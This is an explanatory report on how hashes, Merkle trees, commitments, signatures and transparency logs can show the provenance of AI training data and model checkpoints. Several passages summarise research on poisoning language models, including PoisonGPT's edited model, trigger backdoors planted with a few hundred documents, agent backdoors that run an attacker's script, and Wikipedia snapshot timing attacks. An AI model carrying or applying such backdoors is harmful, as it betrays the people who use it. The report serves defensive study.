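# Cryptographic Provenance and Tamper-Evidence for AI Training Data and Model Checkpoints

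## What hashes, signatures and commitments can and cannot prove

Cryptographic provenance is the practice of recording where a digital object came from, and what has happened to it since, in a form that other people can check by computation. In machine learning, the objects are the corpus, a fixed version of the collection of documents on which a developer trains a model, and the checkpoint, the model's weights as saved at one moment. Developers who publish a model usually describe both in a model card, a short document that accompanies the files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) points out that readers have to take the card at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it. Hashes, signatures and commitments replace some of that trust with checks that anyone can run, but a buyer or auditor needs to know which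 claims still depend on trusting the publisher.

### From corpus to checkpoint

A corpus is a set of files on disk, such as web pages, books, code or transcripts, usually packed by the thousand into larger archives. The developer filters the files, removes markup and duplicates, and converts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. A training program then reads the tokens in batches. For each batch, it computes how far the model's predictions were from the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these steps, the program writes the weights to disk. If someone may want to resume training from that point, it also saves the optimizer state, the running figures that set the size of the next adjustments.

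Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training a model to building software. The training data correspond roughly to the libraries a program depends on, the training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the weights to the finished program. The comparison is useful but limited, because an engineer can usually find and remove a library from a program, whereas a document leaves no identifiable piece in the checkpoint. Any influence it had is spread across billions of weights and mixed with the influence of every other document.

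In a hypothetical case, a developer (the trainer) has trained a model on a corpus of 1,048,576 documents. The checkpoint is 140 GB in 30 files, about the size of 70 billion weights at two bytes each. (The published models that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured ranged from 14 GB to 2,276 GB.) Rights holders and private individuals then object to the use of 300 documents, which must be removed from the corpus. These are fewer than three in every ten thousand documents, but the trainer has already used all 300 to make the checkpoint.

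### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated hash. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang), the US federal standard for these functions, describes the purpose of a digest as detecting whether a message has changed since the digest was computed.

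Two inputs with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that inputs of 257 bits are enough to guarantee such a pair for SHA-256. Security depends on nobody being able to find one, including the person who prepares the data, because a trainer who could construct two documents with the same hash could record the harmless one and train on the other. Hash functions can lose this property over time. NIST, the US standards agency, told federal agencies in 2015 to stop using the older SHA-1 for new signatures and timestamps, and plans to end its remaining uses by 31 December 2030. It recommends the family that includes SHA-256 instead.

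A hash also depends only on a file's exact bytes. Adding one space to the end of a withdrawn article gives it a completely different hash, so comparing hashes will find exact duplicates of the 300 documents but miss all near-duplicates.

The trainer could hash the entire corpus as one long file. A single value would then fix everything, but checking one document against it would take the whole corpus. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs those results, and so on until one value remains, the Merkle root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the definition that most later systems follow. With H for the hash function and || for joining two strings of bytes, it is:

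- for a document: H(00 || document)
- for a pair: H(01 || left hash || right hash)

Here is a tree over eight small documents, with the first eight digits of each SHA-256 value. The values come from *ct_log_verifier_unittest.cc*, a test file in the source code of the Chromium web browser.

```
                               5dc9da79
             d37ee418                            6b47aaf2
    fac54203          5f083f0a          0ebc5d34          ca854ea1
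6e340b9c 96a296d2 0298d122 07506a85 bc1a0643 4271a26b b08693ec 46f6ffad
 doc 0    doc 1    doc 2    doc 3    doc 4    doc 5    doc 6    doc 7
```

Document 0 is empty, so its hash is the hash of the single byte 00. Running `echo -n 00 | xxd -r -p | sha256sum` on Linux reproduces it, printing a value that begins with 6e340b9c. The value above it, fac54203, is the hash of 65 bytes, made up of the byte 01, the 32-byte hash of document 0 and the 32-byte hash of document 1.

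Now suppose an auditor has document 5 and the root 5dc9da79, and wants to know whether the document lies under that root. The trainer sends three hashes, bc1a0643, ca854ea1 and d37ee418. These are the inclusion proof. The auditor works upwards:

1. Hash document 5 with the prefix 00. Result: 4271a26b.
2. Put bc1a0643 on the left and hash the pair. Result: 0ebc5d34.
3. Put ca854ea1 on the right and hash the pair. Result: 6b47aaf2.
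4. Put d37ee418 on the left and hash the pair. Result: 5dc9da79, which is the root.

The document's number determines which side each received hash goes on. Five is 101 in binary, and reading from the right, a 1 puts the received hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. The proof therefore establishes the document's position as well as its presence. Chromium's tests give the verifier this same proof with a wrong position, a missing hash or an altered hash, and require it to reject every variant.

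The method is practical because the proofs grow slowly as the number of documents increases. The trainer has 1,048,576 (2^20) documents, so an inclusion proof for any one of them is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, however long the documents are.

Without the prefixes 00 and 01, the tree would be open to forgery. Someone could join the hashes of documents 4 and 5 into a 64-byte string and present that string as a document. Its hash would equal the value one level up in the tree, so the false document would pass the check. Google's *rfc6962_test.go* (2016) tests for this forgery and also confirms that swapping two leaves changes the result.

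An inclusion proof has two limits that matter for the 300 documents. First, it can show that a document is present, but a tree in this form offers no comparably short proof that a document is absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues use a different structure, a zero-knowledge set, to prove absence. Second, the root covers only the data the trainer included in the tree. If the trainer also used a second corpus without disclosing it, every inclusion proof for the first corpus would still succeed.

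### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

In the worked example, the auditor received bc1a0643, the hash of document 4, which did not concern the auditor. The auditor cannot compute the document from its hash, but can guess the document, hash the guess and compare. An inclusion proof for document 1 would reveal 6e340b9c, which anyone can recognize as the hash of an empty file. Real documents are harder to guess, though not always by much. A form letter whose only unknown is a nine-digit number has a billion possible versions, all of which an ordinary computer can try in minutes.

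A commitment prevents others from testing guesses about a document against its published hash. In a simple version, the trainer draws 32 random bytes, called a salt, and publishes H(salt || document). To open the commitment later, the trainer reveals the salt and the document, and anyone can recompute the value. Balan and colleagues name two properties that a commitment must have. It is hiding if the published value reveals nothing about the content, which the salt ensures here. It is binding if the trainer cannot open it to any other content, which follows from the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. With salted documents as the leaves of a Merkle tree, the trainer can commit to the whole corpus today, open three documents to a regulator next year and keep the rest closed. The regulator then knows that those three have not changed since the commitment, but the commitment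 is not evidence that the trainer used them in training.

Opening a commitment means showing the data, whereas a zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true, such as that a committed corpus contains no document from a given list. Balan and colleagues set out three requirements: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one, and the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This is a much stronger guarantee than a signed promise, but it applies only to the committed data, so even a valid proof is useless if the trainer used a different corpus. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found that nobody had yet built a pipeline with verifiable links all the way from raw data to a model's output. They singled out the step from raw to cleaned data as one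 that existing pipelines could not fully verify.

### Signatures and logs

None of these values identifies who produced it, so an attacker who replaces a checkpoint on a download site can also replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with everyone. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the data (in practice usually a hash of the data), and anyone can check the result with the public key. By the usual standard of security, as Balan and colleagues describe it, an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new one. This depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve, an assumption that can fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported in December that they had found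 weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Signatures also depend on the public key belonging to the supposed signer and on nobody having stolen the private key.

One signature covering all 30 files of a checkpoint is better than 30 separate ones, because files from different versions could get mixed together and each would still have a valid signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends that the trainer sign a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. For the corpus, the trainer can sign the Merkle root, and that one signature covers all 1,048,576 documents.

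Signatures do not stop a trainer from showing one signed manifest to the buyer and a different one to the regulator. A transparency log, a public list of signed statements that the operator can only add to, makes this hard to hide. The best-known logs record the certificates that link websites to their public keys. Laurie and colleagues state that these logs do not prevent certificates from being wrongly issued, but let a website's owner discover such certificates by checking the log. Under their design, a dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people.

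### What a signed claim establishes

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed statements about models into three kinds. An integrity claim gives a model's hash. A provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model. A generic property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. The Coalition words all three to end with "as attested by identity A". That phrase matters because a valid signature establishes only that A made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. To accept the statement as true, a reader has to trust A or check it some other way.

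That further check is easy for an integrity claim, because the buyer can hash the 30 files and compare the hashes. The buyer must still take A's word that these are the files A meant to release. Checking a benchmark score takes more work, but a buyer who has the weights and the test questions can run the test again. A provenance claim is hard to check. Suppose the trainer removes the 300 documents, signs the root of the cleaned corpus, and then signs a statement that the checkpoint came from it, even though the trainer produced the weights from the old corpus and never retrained the model. Every hash matches and every signature verifies. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept this limit of their own signing tool, which on its own gives the user no information about how a model was made.

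The Coalition answers that a consumer who catches A in a false claim will trust A less afterwards. This is a real deterrent for a company with a reputation to lose, but a weak one if nobody outside the company can detect the false claim. The Coalition also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This goes too far, because a signature on a false statement is lasting evidence of who made it and would seem to help the plaintiff.

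The paper's subtitle describes records as "tamper-proof", which is misleading because anyone with access to the disk can alter a signed checkpoint or delete its signature. The right word is "tamper-evident", because the old signature will not verify for an altered checkpoint. The developers of the Go language (2019) use this term for their public log of software hashes. Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody checks for it and rejects files that fail the check or arrive unsigned.

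### What a buyer or an auditor would ask

A buyer who has the files, the signed manifest and the trainer's public key can answer the first of these questions independently within minutes. The others require more evidence from the trainer, and hashes and signatures will not be enough to answer some of them.

- Are the 30 files on my disk the ones that the trainer released?
- Which version of the corpus did the trainer declare, and did the trainer fix it before training began?
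- Is the new corpus the old one minus those 300 documents, with nothing else removed, changed or added?
- Who decided on each removal, and when?
- Can anyone work out from the published evidence what the 300 documents contained?
- Did this checkpoint come from the declared corpus, and from nothing else?
- Do the weights still carry anything of the 300 documents?
- Will anyone be able to check all this in ten years, after the keys have expired and the people who held them have left?

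## Deciding whom the evidence must hold against

A signature that defeats a thief on the network does nothing about a dishonest supplier, so a trainer has to decide whom the evidence must withstand before choosing any cryptography. Six adversaries cover most of what can go wrong with a corpus and a checkpoint:

- someone who alters files in transit
- a compromised model hub
- a data supplier who poisons documents before anyone signs them
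- an insider who holds the signing key
- a trainer who signs false claims about its own run
- a verifier who wants to read the removed documents

### Accident and attack

Disks and networks corrupt files accidentally. The usual defense is a checksum such as CRC32, which ZIP and gzip archives store alongside their contents. CRC32 essentially treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed constant using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. It detects any change to a single bit and misses random damage only about once in four billion cases.

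The remainder is easy to steer, however. Anyone can change a document at will and then calculate four extra bytes that bring the checksum back to its old value. Matches turn up even between short words. "Plumless" and "buckeroo", in lower case, have the same CRC32, as a line of Python confirms by printing 0x4ddb0c25 twice:

```
python3 -c "import zlib; print(hex(zlib.crc32(b'plumless')), hex(zlib.crc32(b'buckeroo')))"
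```

Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A matching CRC32 is good evidence that a download finished intact, but it is no evidence against deliberate tampering.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four groups with reason to attack a leading model: nation-states, insiders, terrorist organizations, and AI agents whose goals have diverged from their developer's. They think nation-states are the most likely attackers. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stolen weights. But an attacker's position matters more than its identity for choosing a mechanism. A state can plant text on the public web, break into a hub, or recruit an employee, and each of these calls for different evidence. A terrorist group with a small budget is mostly limited to the public web. An AI agent that writes its developer's training code already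 has an insider's access.

### Between the trainer and the buyer

Someone who alters a file between the trainer's server and the buyer's disk is the easiest adversary to defeat. The altered file will not match the signed manifest, and the attacker has no key to sign a new one. The attacker can still deliver an older release with a valid signature, so the buyer also needs to know which version to expect.

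A model hub, a site such as Hugging Face from which people download models, is a more attractive target because one change there can reach every user. The attacker may not have to break in. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. They also cite two earlier studies that found fewer than 2% of the models on the site used its signing option. The signed manifest works here too, as long as the private key is not stored on the hub and the buyer knows whose key to look for.

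A 2023 demonstration shows why that last condition matters. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, using ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact in a model's weights. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise answered much as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

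On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, since a toxicity benchmark wouldn't be expected to cover facts about the moon. It does illustrate that testers have to guess which fact to check. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two published their account. Huynh later said, in remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that their company had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. The company was also about to launch a product for proving where models come from, so it had an interest in raising the alarm.

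Nobody had broken into EleutherAI's account. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their model with their own key, and the signature would have verified. A user would have been safe only if they had decided in advance to accept no key but EleutherAI's, and had got that key from somewhere other than the page with the misspelled name.

### Poison in the supplier's data

A dishonest supplier acts before the trainer computes any hashes. The supplier may be a contractor or anyone whose web pages a crawler collects. The most worrying kind of poisoned data plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, so ordinary testing misses it.

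Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also tried half and double the amount of data for the two smaller sizes, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

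Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They compared the perplexity of its output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

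This means that spot checks require more reading as the corpus grows. Suppose an auditor reads n documents drawn at random from a corpus of N. Each poisoned document has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all 250 poisoned documents is roughly (1 − n/N)^250. To push that below 5%, the auditor must read about 1.2% of the corpus, whatever its size. That is about 12,500 documents in the hypothetical corpus of 1,048,576, and 12 million in a corpus of a billion. A sample of 1,000 from the smaller corpus would include a poisoned document only about a fifth of the time. If attackers had to poison a fixed share instead, say 0.1%, then 3,000 random documents would be enough for either corpus.

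A Merkle root prevents the trainer from substituting cleaner documents during such a check, because the auditor can pick positions at random and demand the documents at those positions with their inclusion proofs. It does not change the odds that the sample includes a poisoned document.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a backdoor with a more dangerous aim, making the model download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

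In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 200 times as much poison, the same trigger worked on 20% of prompts. At that higher dose, a company's name in a file path, which can occur naturally, worked as a trigger on 92.7% of prompts.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In the 161 runs that *SilentCall* (2026) reports, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data surrounded them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers some reassurance about larger models. Its poison pushed models to favor one named entity over another, and after instruction tuning, about 40% of the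 effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 1.3 billion. However, this harm differs from a backdoor, and the models were small. A near-constant count seems well supported for backdoors, but the number varies with the behavior, so an auditor should not treat 250 as a safety threshold.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the auditor would recognize a poisoned document by reading it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned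 Michael. An auditor who read one of the poisoned lists would see only numbers, and a trial training run on the suspect batch alone would not reveal the problem.

Automatic filters read everything, which removes the sampling problem, but they need extraordinary accuracy. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that against a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, an attacker has to submit a thousand times as much to get 250 documents through. That is still only 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. (They assume 1,150 tokens per document. With the average of 1,680 that Souly and colleagues report, it would be 0.00042%.)

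### Why sign data that may be poisoned

Signing a corpus does not detect poisoning, which is the main objection to it. The root of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents is as valid as the root of a clean one, and its signature also verifies. A buyer might even trust the poisoned corpus more because somebody signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly concedes that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness.

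The Coalition replies that signed claims have a named author and let an auditor trace a faulty model back to the data that caused the fault. Suppose each supplier signs every batch it delivers, and the trainer records which batches went into which corpus. If someone later discovers a trigger and identifies one of the poisoned documents, the trainer can look up its hash, find the batch and the supplier's signature, and inspect that batch first. The trainer can also list every checkpoint whose provenance record names a corpus containing the batch, and recall those models. The supplier cannot plausibly deny delivering the documents, nor can the trainer blame the supplier for documents that were never in the batch.

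Much of what Banerjee and Aarne ask of provenance would serve this kind of search:

- a stable source address and a timestamp for each document from the web
- the name of the model that generated each synthetic document
- a chain of custody that outside suppliers can show to their customers
- a log of every filter and transformation applied to the data
- a signed record for each checkpoint, with its data sources, settings and test results
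- regular comparison of the model in service with the hash of the approved one

They would also like a snapshot of the training state at every step, but admit that storage would probably become a bottleneck. With the 140 GB checkpoint, storing the weights alone for a thousand steps would take 140 TB.

Tracing and recall help only after somebody has found the poisoned data. The batch may also trace back to a supplier who collected the pages in good faith, and deleting it from the corpus leaves the backdoor in the model's weights. Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data, and they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before executing them. A trainer who fears poisoned data needs such checks as well as signatures.

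### When the signer is the problem

An insider who holds the signing key can make signatures that no verifier can tell from honest ones, and so can an outsider who gains control of the signing process. In May 2026, attackers planted code in a cache that the release process of TanStack, a software project, later loaded. The code read a login token from that process's memory and used it to sign and publish 84 malicious package files. SLSA (2026), a standards project for recording how software was built, reports that the attestations correctly named the builder, the repository and the workflow, so checking for the expected builder would not have helped. Both publishing runs had ended in failure and yet had released packages, and SLSA says an alert for that would have caught the attack within minutes.

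The Coalition for Secure AI argues that attackers must compromise several parties to hide their involvement, for instance both the system that builds an artifact and the one that issues signing credentials. The TanStack case weakens that argument, because control of the release process was enough to obtain a genuine signature.

A transparency log helps if buyers reject any signature missing from it, because the insider must then leave a public entry. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the protection works only if publishers watch the log for signatures they did not intend. Someone other than the key holder should therefore watch the log.

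Some insiders can damage a model without a signing key. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. If nobody notices such interference, the company signs the damaged weights in good faith. The Coalition advises signing a model as early as possible and again at publication. This exposes changes made between the two signatures, but not changes made during training.

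A dishonest trainer is harder still to catch, because it holds the key, writes the records and decides what goes into the log. One example is the trainer that signs for the cleaned corpus but never retrains. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

Signatures don't protect against a trainer who lies about the training data. A commitment published before training stops the trainer from changing the declared corpus afterwards, and a log can expose contradictory declarations. To check whether the declaration is true, a verifier needs evidence from the training computation. That could be a replay check, in which the verifier re-runs sampled pieces of the training and compares the resulting weights, or a zero-knowledge proof that the training took place as declared. A replay check also has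 to account for the possibility that the trainer may forge the training transcript.

### When the verifier is the problem

The curious verifier is entitled to check the redacted corpus, but uses the evidence to work out what the 300 removed documents contained. It might be a competitor, a journalist or a litigant. None of the tools in this report can detect this adversary, because it alters no files and can test guesses against the published hashes in private. The trainer therefore has to limit what the evidence reveals before releasing it, by using salted commitments and a redactable signature, which stays valid after permitted parts are removed. An ordinary signature can make a leak worse. If a removed document leaks with its salt and inclusion proof, the trainer's signature on the old root confirms that the document is genuine.

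Protecting against a lying trainer can conflict with protecting against a curious verifier. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that some methods of proving how a model was trained require giving the verifier the entire dataset, so they can't be used when the data must stay private. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this conflict in principle, but in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of none that had scaled to large models.

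In the table, "no" means the adversary gets past the mechanism. CRC32 has no column because the answer would be "no" in every row.

| Adversary | Signed manifest or root | Transparency log | Salted commitment | Replay check | Zero-knowledge proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters files in transit | Detects it | Can reveal that a newer release exists | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
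| Controls the model hub | Detects it, if the buyer knows whose key to expect | Can reveal that a newer release exists | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Poisons data before signing | No, but identifies the supplier if suppliers sign | No, but dates the delivery | No, but keeps random spot checks honest | No, the run really used the data | No, for the same reason |
| Holds the signing key | No | Detects it, if the trainer reads the log and buyers require an entry | No | Detects weights that the declared run did not produce | Detects weights that the declared run did not produce |
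| Signs false claims about its own run | No | Exposes contradictory statements only | Prevents later changes to the declared corpus | Detects it, within the limits of sampling | Detects it, where such a proof is feasible |
| Wants the removed content | No | No | Prevents guessing while the salts stay secret | No, the verifier sees training data | Reveals nothing beyond the statement proved |

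## Recording a corpus and its edit history

Before signing a corpus, the trainer has to decide which bytes make up each document, what to record about its source, and how each new version of the corpus refers to the previous one. Most of this is routine engineering. Proving that a web page came from the site named in the record is much harder, and trainers rarely have good evidence of this.

### From documents to a signed root

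The same text can reach the trainer as different bytes, which changes its hash. Windows programs usually end a line with two bytes and Linux programs with one. A file can store the letter é as a single character (C3 A9 in UTF-8) or as an e followed by an accent (65 CC 81). On Linux, `printf hello | sha256sum` prints a hash beginning with 2cf24dba, while `echo hello | sha256sum`, which adds a line break, prints one beginning with 5891b5b5.

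The trainer needs a canonical form, a published rule that gives each text exactly one sequence of bytes. A reasonable rule is UTF-8 with composed characters and one-byte line endings. The rule should change little else, because spaces affect the meaning of some kinds of source code. The trainer must also train on the canonical text, or the hashes won't match the data used in training.

Next, the trainer writes a short record for each document:

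- the hash of the canonical text
- the hash of the raw bytes that the crawler received
- the source address and the time of retrieval
- the licence
- the hash of the program that extracted the text
- a random salt, so that nobody can test guesses against the record's hash

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar design, hashing each training example together with its source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing. Nobody can then change a recorded licence without changing the root, though the hash does not show whether that licence was correct.

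The trainer must also mark where each field ends. For sound recordings, *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes hashing a sample's number, its label and two file hashes, joined end to end. Taken literally, that formula produces the same bytes for sample 12 with label 3 as for sample 1 with label 23. Writing the length of each field in front of it removes the ambiguity.

The hashes of the records become the leaves of the Merkle tree. For the hypothetical corpus, an inclusion proof is still 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The tree has 2,097,151 hashes and takes up 67 MB, so the trainer can easily keep all of it. Building the tree is also quick. Meiklejohn and colleagues committed to 100 million entries in 96 seconds, using a more elaborate structure.

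The trainer can also use that structure to prove that a document is absent, which a rights holder may want to know. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' design, the trainer computes each document's position in the tree by running its text through a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with a secret key and lets the key holder prove that the output is correct. If someone asks about an article, the trainer computes where it would have to be and proves that the position is empty. The proof covers only that exact text, so it doesn't rule out a copy with one word changed.

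Finally, the trainer signs the root together with the number of documents and the canonical rule. Signing tools for models can do part of this job. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes extending one of them, OpenSSF Model Signing, to datasets, with all the hashes in one manifest. But a manifest of files is coarser than a tree of documents. If the trainer packs 1,024 documents into each archive, an auditor needs all 1,024 to check one against the manifest.

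### Chaining the versions

Each new version gets a signed statement of its own that refers to the previous one. After the trainer withdraws the 300 documents, the chain has two statements:

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Root | R1 | R2 |
| Previous root | none | R1 |
| Documents | 1,048,576 | 1,048,276 |
| Added | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 300 |
| Program | hash of the collection code | hash of the removal script |

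It is safer to include the hash of the entire previous statement as well as its root. Otherwise the trainer could later sign a second statement for version 1 with the same root but a different program, and version 2's statement would be consistent with either one.

An auditor can check the step from version 1 to version 2 without seeing the surviving documents. The auditor needs the two statements and the list of leaf hashes for each version, about 34 MB per list.

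1. Check both signatures with the trainer's public key.
2. Check that the previous root in version 2 is R1, and that 1,048,576 − 300 = 1,048,276.
3. Rebuild both trees from the lists and compare the results with R1 and R2.
4. Compare the lists. Exactly 300 hashes should have disappeared, and there should be no new ones.
5. Have the trainer open the 300 missing records, and match them with the removal requests. (If the auditor must not learn what they contained, the trainer needs a redactable signature instead.)

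The fourth check matters most because the trainer could write any numbers into the statement. If the trainer secretly swapped one document for another, the comparison would show 301 hashes gone and one new. A spot check of 1,000 random documents from version 2 would include the new document only about one time in a thousand. The comparison works only if the trainer keeps the same salt for each surviving document, since a new salt would change the document's hash.

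A filter or deduplication program may remove thousands of documents that nobody asked the trainer to withdraw. To check such a step, an auditor has to run the program on the old version of the corpus and compare the output's root with the one recorded for the new version. This works only if the program gives the same output every time. A deduplicator that keeps whichever copy it reaches first may not, especially when it runs on many machines at once. The program's hash should also cover its settings and the weights of any model it uses to judge quality. If the auditor cannot re-run the program, the hash only identifies the program the trainer claims to have used.

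The tree can also be arranged to make changes easy to locate. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali, 2026) gives each column of a data table its own subtree. A text corpus could have one subtree per supplier, so changing one supplier's documents would leave the hashes of the other subtrees unchanged. If the tree is instead built over a single flat list, removing one document shifts every later one and changes most of the hashes to its right.

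The same checks protect the trainer internally. In the pipeline that *Poisoned Acoustics* describes, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the training program loads no data unless the root matches.

### What the chain misses

If version 1 contained poisoned pages or false licences, version 2 inherits them and every check still passes. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) proposed a signed hash tree covering a whole training run and warned of the same limit.

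Wikipedia shows how an authentic first version can still be bad. Its volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but training corpora usually take their text from periodic snapshots. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that the snapshot program works through the articles in order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it will reach a given article, and edit the article just before. Moderators may revert the edit minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it permanently.

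The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edit times that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. They expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attack well below that. Hashing the snapshot would preserve any malicious text in it, so a delay before edits enter the snapshot would help more. The researchers estimated that giving moderators a day instead of five minutes to revert bad edits would raise the share caught from 50% to 90%.

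The chain also leaves out anything the trainer discarded before version 1. Because the trainer writes the dates, it could produce the whole chain just before an audit. To prevent such backdating, the trainer should publish each version's root when it creates that version, somewhere it cannot later edit. Ali points out that the administrator of a central registry of hashes can silently rewrite its history. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests git, a certificate-style transparency log or a blockchain. Git alone is a weak choice because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history unless other people keep copies.

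### Where the pages came from

Nothing so far stops a trainer from recording a false source address. The trainer could copy an article from a site that forbids copying, record a site with a free licence as the source, and sign the result.

A saved copy of the crawler's connection to the site would not prove to anyone else that the page is genuine. Websites send pages over TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with https. The server proves its identity with a certificate, then agrees on shared secret keys with the crawler. It uses one of these keys to attach a check value to everything it sends, which lets the crawler confirm that the page is genuine. But the crawler holds the same key, so, as TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, it can alter the page afterwards and compute a new check value that fits.

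The cleanest solution would be for publishers to sign their pages, and a format for this already exists. Chrome for Developers' *How to measure and optimize signed exchanges* describes a signed exchange as a file that holds a page and its address, signed with the site's own certificate. Anyone can store the file and pass it on. However, the format was designed to speed up browsing, and web.dev's *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)* gives a maximum validity of seven days. A crawler that logged the signature within that time could still keep it as evidence. But in July, Google Trust Services' *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (2026) announced the end of the certificates that the format requires, because the standard "was not widely adopted".

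Another option is to bring a witness into the connection. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) was the first system to do this without special hardware or changes to the website, and the open-source project TLSNotary offers working software for this approach. The crawler and a notary each hold part of the session keys and encrypt jointly, so the crawler alone cannot forge the server's check values. The notary, which learns the time and length of the exchange but not its content, then signs an attestation. The crawler can later reveal all or part of the page.

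Doing this for a whole corpus takes a lot of time and bandwidth. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), fetching a page of only 2 KB took 3.6 seconds on a fiber connection and 14.5 seconds on cable. At 3.6 seconds each, fetching the 1,048,576 documents one at a time would take 44 days. TLSNotary estimates that a 100 KB page requires about 39 MB of uploads, so the crawler would upload about 41 TB to authenticate 105 GB of pages.

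In a faster mode, the notary relays the encrypted traffic, and the crawler then proves in zero knowledge what the traffic contained. That cuts the time to between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds. However, according to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker on the network between the notary and the website could impersonate the site.

Neither mode produces evidence that convinces everyone. The notary could have helped the crawler fabricate the whole exchange, so outsiders must trust that it did not. TLSNotary (2026) says every current protocol of this kind has this limitation. A regulator could avoid the problem by acting as the notary itself, but only while the trainer is collecting the pages, because a page may change or vanish later. Notarization therefore seems more practical for a few thousand valuable or disputed sources than for an entire crawl.

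Public pages don't need to be hidden from the witness, and for them the TLSNotary project considers it more efficient to put the witness in the middle of the connection, where it can read the page. A trainer can also replace the notary with several independent crawlers that fetch the same page from different networks and sign what they receive. The crawlers should compare the extracted text, because the raw bytes will often differ in advertisements or timestamps. Forging a page would then require all of the crawlers to collude.

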